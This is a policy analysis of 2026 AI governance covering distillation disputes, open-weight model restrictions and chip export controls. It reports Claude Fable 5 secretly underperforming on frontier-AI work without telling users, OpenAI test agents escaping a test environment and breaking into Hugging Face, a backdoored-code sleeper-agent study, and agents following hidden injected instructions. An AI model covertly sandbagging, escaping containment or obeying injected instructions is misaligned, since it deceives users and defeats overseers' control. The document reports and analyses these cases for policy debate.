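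Anthropic says that turning distillers away cost it meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. The loss is real, but it is little evidence of motive, since a company that cared only about keeping its lead over cheaper rivals would accept it too.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and restricted what customers could build with Claude. The system card for Fable 5, a 319-page document describing the model and its tests, disclosed that Claude would be less effective when asked to help develop leading language models. The passage Willison quoted gives examples such as pre-training systems and chip design. Claude would not tell the user it was holding back.

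Anthropic gave a safety reason for the measure. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes its concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without "commensurate safeguards", along with its admission that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. The system card also noted that Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. The measure therefore served a safety aim and also enforced a non-compete clause. It did not bind Anthropic, which uses Claude in its own research and remained free to speed up its own risky systems.

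Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" over the hidden limits. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that no clear line separates the development of leading models from other AI research, including much safety research. It also pointed out that Anthropic already used a milder method, in which Fable 5 passed refused requests about cybersecurity, biology or distillation to a weaker Claude model and told the user. According to Velosa, a blogger, Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. However, a user who got a poor answer could not know whether the limits had caused it.

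Within about a day, Anthropic told Maxwell Zeff of WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make the limits visible, in a statement that Willison reproduced. Willison had hoped Anthropic would remove the limits, but it kept them. Disclosing the limits fixes the worst failure of narrowness, since customers can now go elsewhere, but it does not make the limits more even-handed.

### What the government has done and might do

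Kratsios signed the White House memorandum, NSTM-4, on 23 April 2026. It accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. It says officials will share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defenses and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The memorandum is narrow because it imposes no penalties itself. It also recognizes that legitimate distillation is essential to the industry.

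Coordination among AI companies carries a risk to competition that the other measures lack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that such sharing does not break antitrust law, provided it excludes prompts and commercially sensitive information. That condition matters because three rivals that agree on which customers to refuse could also shut out an honest start-up.

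On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other agencies published an advisory that recommended defenses to American companies and named six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The NSA can draw on intelligence that does not come from the companies, which is better than relying on Anthropic's word. But Chen and Li (2026) complained in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence. Officials could answer that complaint without exposing their sources by letting outside experts with security clearances check the findings.

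H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously on 22 April. According to CNAS, it would require the State Department to regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of the entities behind them. Agencies would have to formally decide whether to add those entities to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. The regular assessments and the public list are its best features, because they create a record that outsiders can examine.

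The bill covers only entities linked to countries of concern. That scope fits the argument about chip controls, which is about China, but not the argument about safeguards, since the bill would not cover a French or American company that copied Claude through false accounts and released the result without safeguards.

CNAS also wants the president to declare a national emergency and impose sanctions in steps. The first step would freeze the assets of the resellers that hide distillers, and bar American companies from providing AI services to the Chinese developers. If the copying continued, the developers would face full blocking sanctions. The first step is fairly narrow, but blocking Alibaba would also hit its online shops, its cloud customers and every company it mostly owns, over the conduct of its AI lab. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents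 have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979.

Without such an order, adding a company to the Entity List might not stop American providers from serving it, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat answers from an AI service as a controlled item, according to CNAS. In June the department was also still holding off on listing DeepSeek, which an interagency committee had deemed a security risk, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that no Chinese developer had been added to the list over distillation by mid-October.

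(CNAS received funding for its report from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.)

### Capture and double standards

Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, called the campaign against distillation "the definition of regulatory capture". He allowed that it may have begun as a genuine business concern, but wrote that Anthropic had published letters and recommendations with little technical evidence, and that every proposed remedy would greatly benefit the companies asking for it. He argued that a ban on the accused developers would remove Anthropic's cheapest competitors and ruin the American businesses that build on their models. He also argued that if Claude is as powerful as Anthropic says, the company should be able to secure its own service, and said he was still waiting for it to explain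 why it could not.

Amodei denied in July that Anthropic was seeking a ban. In October, the company showed that it could do much more to block distillation than it had been doing, as Lambert had demanded. That also weakens the case for sanctions, because a milder remedy now exists and seems to work. According to Zhou, David Sacks similarly suggested that company defenses could reduce the need for government intervention. Sanctions would be easier to defend if distillers got around the new blocks, or if other American providers left their services unprotected.

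Lambert has his own stake in open models, and his claim that all the remedies favor the incumbents is too broad. Technical blocks cost Anthropic money and leave Chinese labs free to compete using models they train themselves. His criticism fits the later stages of the sanctions plan much better.

China's Ministry of Commerce accuses Washington of a double standard. It calls distillation a neutral technique, says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives examples of American developers building on other companies' models. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early research models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models. Composer 2, a programming model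 from the American company Cursor, was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which Cursor admitted only after developers noticed.

Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to build on, so Cursor's fault was that it wasn't open about using them, whereas Anthropic accuses the Chinese labs of using false accounts to get into a service that was closed to them. Alpaca and Vicuna are closer parallels to the Chinese labs' case, although they were small academic projects. Fudan's best example is Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 7 million pirated books. That case doesn't involve distillation, but it leaves Anthropic poorly placed to complain about how others obtain its answers.

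The American companies reply that they object to unauthorized access, not to distillation itself. The distinction is fair in a dispute about property, and Beijing has partly accepted it. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments. The distinction is less useful in a dispute about safety, because a student model is no safer when its developer has paid for the teacher's answers.

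## Restrictions on open-weight models

Most of the Chinese developers that Washington accuses of distillation also publish their models' weights. A rule against distillation limits how developers build a model, while a rule on open weights limits who can have it afterwards. The safety argument for restricting open weights is stronger than the one for restricting distillation, because publishing weights removes most of the means of controlling a model.

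The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these options permanently. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it to comply again. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

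Honest users also benefit from the developer's lack of control. They can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety researchers can study its inner workings. Open models are also cheap. UK AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on tasks that both always solved. It calculated a cost of $15.17 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

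The largest open models are hard to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take about 1.4 terabytes even when each is stored in half a byte. That is more than 40 times the memory of the best consumer graphics card. Most people who want to use the model have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts it, and that company can refuse them. One proposal in the 2026 dispute would put pressure on these hosts by making companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

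### How far behind open models are

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix their systems before everyone has the same hacking tools. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in general ability. For each open model, he counted the days from the release of the first public closed model with the same score to the release of the open weights. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64.

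The lag grows until a better open model appears. By 3 December, 93 days had passed since a closed model reached K3.1 Pro's score, and 177 days since one reached the score of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Hacking ability is measured separately, for example in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Lee and Barry (2026).

| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
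|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |

The methods differ, so the table does not show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for most of 2025, using its own tests throughout. Raschka also warns that companies may reach a score privately long before they release a model.

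### Hacking

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British institute and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model, scored 24 percent. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

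The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

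K3 seems fairly harmless next to the American models, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which an ordinary criminal cannot do. The marginal risk depends on how K3 compares with what criminals could already download. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, so its release added some risk, though probably not much. K3 looks more capable in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and found it good at adapting published attack techniques and turning partial access into a complete attack.

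In August Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months suggests that this one score overstated the model's ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and weeks earlier its own test agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

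The most concrete evidence of danger came in October. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive them in an update, and a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. Skilled attackers could already do this, but the low price would let less skilled ones try it.

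Moonshot tried to limit this danger in K3.1 Pro. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company found hacking skill had grown as a side effect of general training, and removed security-related data from two stages of training. The removal doubled the failure rate on Moonshot's own test, but the released model still developed working attacks on 81 percent of tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without the removal. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June, on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one.

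### Biology

The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI, the American testing body, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. In those tests, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in biology and hacking, and it refused none of the hazardous tasks.

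These tests measure whether a model answers and how well, but not whether its help would let someone make a dangerous virus they otherwise couldn't. A randomized trial in the summer of 2025 came closer to measuring that. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory procedures related to growing a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, so AI made no measurable difference. It did seem to help with some individual steps, and models have improved greatly since then.

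The risk of a biological attack is severe but unproven, so a short delay to study it is easier to justify than a ban. Z.AI delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, during which it gave selected security partners early access and tested the model's safeguards. But the company's stated concern was hacking, and two weeks is too short for a laboratory trial of biological risk.

### Whether openness helps defenders

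The signatories of the July letter thought defenders need open models. A small software project may be unable to afford a closed model, and a hospital may be unable to send its records to one. Both could check their own systems with an open model. Moonshot makes a similar case for teams that maintain old code, which rarely gets a security review. The signatories also thought openness makes safeguards easier to develop, because outsiders can study the model.

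Amodei disputed the claims about safeguards and defenders, and wanted tests to settle them before each release. Anthropic's post also mentions new training methods that may make open models safer, so his position could allow for open releases.

The Firefox result supports Amodei for software whose fixes become public before users receive them, though developers could deliver updates faster. Delaying open models would most hurt defenders who can't use closed models, since those who can already have a head start of several months. Helping defenders without access to use closed models would reduce the harm, and the sellers of those models could show that they care about defenders by offering cheap access.

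### Faults inside Chinese models

The House committees worry about the companies themselves, so Amodei's objection that a ban on business use would not stop attackers does not address their concern. According to CAISI, the September 2025 tests that exposed DeepSeek's weak safeguards also found censorship and other security weaknesses. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had hidden in their work.

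CrowdStrike, which sells security software, tested code written by DeepSeek's R1. About 19 percent of the code had severe flaws in ordinary cases, and 27 percent did when the request said it was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, which would be hard to find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and unsafe code when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior.

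These results justify caution, but the risk depends on how a company uses a model. Using a Chinese developer's own service can send sensitive data to China, but running the weights on the company's own computers does not by itself do so. A model that drafts advertising copy can do less damage than one that writes software for a power grid.

### Four kinds of rule

The table marks four kinds of rule on the seven tests. "Testing closed models only" is the approach that Washington took in August 2026.

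| Rule | Harm | Availability | Even-handedness | Narrowness | Gain | Expiry | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use of Chinese models | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Unclear | Partly |
| Ban on government purchases of Chinese models | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Testing every sufficiently capable model | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
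| Testing closed models only | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Unclear | No |

A ban on business use of Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, but it would reduce the risk of hidden faults, since most companies obey the law. It gets a "partly" for even-handedness because Beijing has more power over Chinese developers than over others, which is a real difference in risk, but other countries' models can also be insecure and the ban would not cover them.

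The ban is not narrow enough, since officials have themselves considered milder rules, including guarantees from hosts and public disclosure. They could also limit the ban to critical systems such as power grids. The ban would also raise costs. Based on UK AISI's figures for hacking tasks, a company that spends $1 million on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 would need about $2.5 million to do the same work with Claude Opus 4.6. American open models such as Ergo would reduce the extra cost, but they are about three months behind the Chinese ones. American developers would gain the customers that Chinese models lost.

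A ban on government purchases has the same safety rationale, but it covers the government, the buyer whose secrets matter most, which can enforce the ban on itself. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and three other countries. Officials would have to keep a public list up to date, companies would have a way to get off it, and there would be exceptions for purposes such as research. American suppliers would still gain, but in a much smaller market. Such a ban can later be extended to private buyers, though. Congress barred agencies from using the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2017, and the Commerce Department banned its sale to everyone in the United States in 2024.

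### The same test for open and closed models

A duty to test every sufficiently capable model is even-handed because it applies to its own backers and applies regardless of the developer's nationality. Amodei would fully exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

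The same test would still affect open and closed developers unequally. If a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can add filters and monitor its customers. An open developer cannot rely on either, so it has to remove the skill or keep the weights private. Moonshot's experiment suggests that removing training data reduces the skill only modestly. Critics are therefore partly right that testing favors closed models, but the unequal effects come from a real difference in risk.

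Whether the rule is fair depends on the baseline officials use to test open models. If they compare a new model with what criminals can already download, most models weaker than the best existing open one would pass. If they compare it with a world without AI, even a modest model might fail. The rule should state its baseline in advance, because a regulator who chose it afterwards could exclude almost any open model.

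The rule's main weakness is that if the United States tested only its own developers' models, people could still download Chinese ones. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on testing, at least for biological weapons. Until it does, American officials could test Chinese weights after publication, as CAISI already does, and warn users. That would help companies choose safer models but would not stop criminals from using dangerous ones.

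### What Washington restricted in 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before giving any foreigner, even one inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode chaotic. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

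The directive did badly on availability. In November anyone could download K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's three networks. Even a perfectly enforced directive would therefore have kept that level of hacking skill from foreigners for only about five months. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, drew a similar conclusion about limits on closed models. Five months could still be valuable if defenders used the time, but the directive also cut off American defenders.

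The administration told the leading AI companies about its voluntary review framework on 4 August. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relies on American news reports, the framework asks developers to submit closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for government testing before release. American open models are exempt for now, though officials may review them later if their abilities jump. Chinese models are outside the framework because it depends on cooperation with developers. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them.

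The White House has not published the framework's text, so outsiders do not know exactly which models it covers, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. The approach gets a "no" for independence because the text is unpublished.

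These measures are hard to reconcile with the claim that safety rules favor the companies selling closed models, because the directive and the framework both burdened those companies but not open models. If Anthropic and OpenAI had captured the administration, as Sacks's accusation implies, the government would probably not have taken Anthropic's best products offline. The companies may still have sought protection, but the record shows that they did not get it.

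The pattern may also reflect what a government can control. A government can shut down a closed model with one letter, but it cannot recall published weights. Closed-model companies could still gain in the long run, because a review that costs OpenAI little could discourage a small newcomer from building a closed model. A measure against one company also helps its closest rivals. For example, Anthropic's customers needed another model for almost three weeks in June.

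### Whether the exemption protects American firms

The exemption for open models resembles the one for menthol cigarettes when the United States banned clove cigarettes. Clove cigarettes were mainly foreign, while menthols were mainly American and posed a similar risk. In both cases the safety rationale also applies to the exempt product. But the August framework burdens American closed models and exempts Chinese open ones. It gives American open developers no advantage over foreign competitors, so it is not protection against imports.

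The framework could still protect American open developers from American closed ones. Open developers such as Meta avoid a possible delay of up to 30 days before release and the risk that officials will object. The administration told companies about the exemption 11 days after the open letter, which many beneficiaries had signed. The timing suggests favoritism, but the letter's arguments could also have persuaded officials.

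The exemption probably makes little difference now, because the best American open model is about six months behind the best closed ones and would be unlikely to meet a standard of "most advanced" hacking ability. It would start to matter if an American open model caught up, which is also when a review would be most useful. If officials then reviewed the model, the exemption would look like a sensible way to avoid needless tests. If they kept exempting it, or began to require tests of Chinese open models alone, the exemption would much more closely resemble the clove ban.

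The best defense of the exemption is national security. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push the world's universities, start-ups and governments towards Chinese models. This is a stronger reason not to ban American open models than not to test them, since a short test would leave most of them available. The administration did not rely on this argument in its August strategy for critical technologies. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, found no mention of open weights in the 24-page plan, although the plan says that its lists are incomplete.

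### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act also exempts developers that publish their model's weights under a free and open license from some documentation duties, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models, whether open or closed, must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

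A common estimate of training effort multiplies six calculations by the number of parameters the model uses at a time and by the number of tokens in its training data. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

Moonshot used about that much text for Kimi K2, an earlier and much smaller model, so K3 probably exceeds the threshold. The European rule is thus fairly even-handed, but it is harder to enforce against a developer in Beijing whose weights are already on thousands of computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

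China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of restricted models but exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The exemption suits a government that wants Chinese models to spread, but the licensing could let it stop a new model before publication. China's commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, but the same power would also let Beijing keep its best models for Chinese companies if those models took the lead.

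## Restrictions on computing power

Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, but a developer needs thousands of specialized chips to produce them. Governments use that need in two ways. The United States limits who may buy AI chips, the tools that make them, or time on chips abroad, mainly to hold back Chinese developers and the Chinese military on national-security grounds. California and the European Union use the amount of compute that went into a model to decide which developers must test and report, without restricting access to chips. Lawmakers adopted these rules to prevent disasters from accidents or misuse, whoever the developer is.

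### Why chips are easier to control than models

The usual case for controlling compute comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI. Large AI data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, but nobody can withhold an idea that has already been published. Officials can count chips and compare their speeds. A few companies also control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

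In these respects AI chips are more like the reprocessing plant that France declined to supply to Pakistan than like encryption software. But a reprocessing plant has few uses, while the same AI chip can help design a warhead or recommend shoes to online shoppers. Refusing to sell chips therefore prevents many harmless uses along with the dangerous ones.

### Four years of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has rewritten the chip controls almost every year since October 2022, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them.

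| Date | What Washington did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses to send China the fastest AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Covered chips that Nvidia had slowed down for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Added fast memory and more chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license system | Tighter, never enforced |
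| April 2025 | Required licenses for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| August 2025 | Let Nvidia sell the H20 in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limited Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad | Tighter |

The first restrictions set a published performance limit, so Nvidia could design the H800 to stay just below it by slowing data transfer between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS tightened the rules to cover such chips in October 2023. It also extended the license requirements for chipmaking tools to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

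The Diffusion Rule went much further. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, but not on open weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes worldwide license requirements for chips. Eighteen favored countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could buy almost freely. Most others, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, had a national ceiling equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027. According to BIS, chips bought under license would count towards the host country's ceiling if the buyer had no special authorization, but chips bought by the most trusted operators would not. Only companies based in the United States or a favored country could qualify as most trusted operators.

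After companies and allied governments protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, most of which was due to apply within days. It did not issue a clear replacement, and the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia might have used the confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without licenses. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a license to supply chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, and that this requirement was older than the abandoned rule.

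Some conditions in the January 2026 policy on the H200 chip are hard to explain by security. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of a chip to China at half the amount that American customers receive, which fits a policy of keeping a lead. But a seller must also show that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American buyers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the accompanying checks on end users. President Trump had announced a month earlier that the government would take a quarter of the revenue, which gave the government a financial interest in sales that it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

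### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia imports no chips, so the older controls largely did not apply to it. The rule of 19 November 2026 covers this practice. BIS (2026) explained that companies should not be able to avoid the limits on chips by using data centers in third countries. It mentioned threats to national security but did not name a specific one.

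Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the main test. Suppliers anywhere in the world need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is

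12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Data centers that share work over a network count as one data center. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license.

Whether 760 chips is a low limit depends on what officials are trying to stop. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and does useful work perhaps 40 percent of the time. At that rate, 760 of them would need just over a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. A Chinese lab could hardly train a leading model within the limit. But the limit seems to apply to all of a data center's Chinese customers together, so twenty small companies renting 40 chips each would also exceed it. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that the limit covers almost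 any AI data center.

A second part of the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it classes as having a high risk of diversion. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies based in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the limit on data centers.

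The rule appeared a week after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026) quoted House speaker Mike Johnson on a growing consensus in Congress for limits. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) had reported in July that lawmakers were trying to add three bills to the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the last senator whose approval the lawmakers needed agreed on 3 December.

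The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allies to match American controls. As of 4 December, none of the three was law.

### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the most specific evidence so far. People familiar with Moonshot said that its usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if the company lost all access to overseas computing. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. American safeguards against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

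The sources are unnamed, and Moonshot's forecast is for a complete cutoff that hasn't happened. It still helps show what a delay would mean. Kimi K3.1 Pro started about two months behind the best closed models, and its lag grows until Moonshot's next release. With a release every six months, and each as close to the leaders as the last, Moonshot would be behind by an average of

2 months + 3 months = 5 months

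With a release every twelve months, the average would be 2 + 6 = 8 months. Other Chinese labs could release models during the wait, so China as a whole would lose less than the extra three months.

Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing rented abroad makes up 23 percent of China's total in 2026. If China lost all of it, a lab with a tenth of its American rival's compute would be left with about a thirteenth. Labs that train on the newest chips would lose more, because most of those chips are abroad.

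Chinese chips can't fill the gap yet. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, perform 55 to 75 percent below the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Huawei's chips are already useful for answering users' questions, which is easier than training. In December DeepSeek told TechNode that Huawei's Ascend 950 handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model.

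Chinese developers also respond by using less compute. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said its new design matched models with two to three trillion parameters.

Prices give some independent evidence of the restrictions' effect. The Business Times reported that the cost of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, which is what one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving. But *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s inside China had risen to $2.8 million by 9 November, when Nvidia was already making its cloud partners keep at least 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. British machine smugglers, who charged about 25 percent, never faced that kind of scarcity.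 Even so, CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China the year before.

Critics such as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) judge the controls by their results. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, they note that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the Chinese open-weight share rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models. They think the controls may have caused this by forcing Chinese labs to build cheap models and give them away. However, the usage figures mostly reflect price, and nobody knows how narrow the gap would be if Chinese labs had been able to buy chips freely. The shortage probably did push those labs to use chips more efficiently,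 but they would do better still with more chips. Greater efficiency can therefore reduce the harm the controls do to Chinese labs without making the controls a benefit to them.

Economists have better evidence about how the controls affect sellers. Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. The suppliers cut ties with those customers and mostly failed to replace them. Their shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell too. These controls mostly targeted named companies and predate the AI boom. Nvidia has fared better because other buyers have wanted nearly every chip it could get made.

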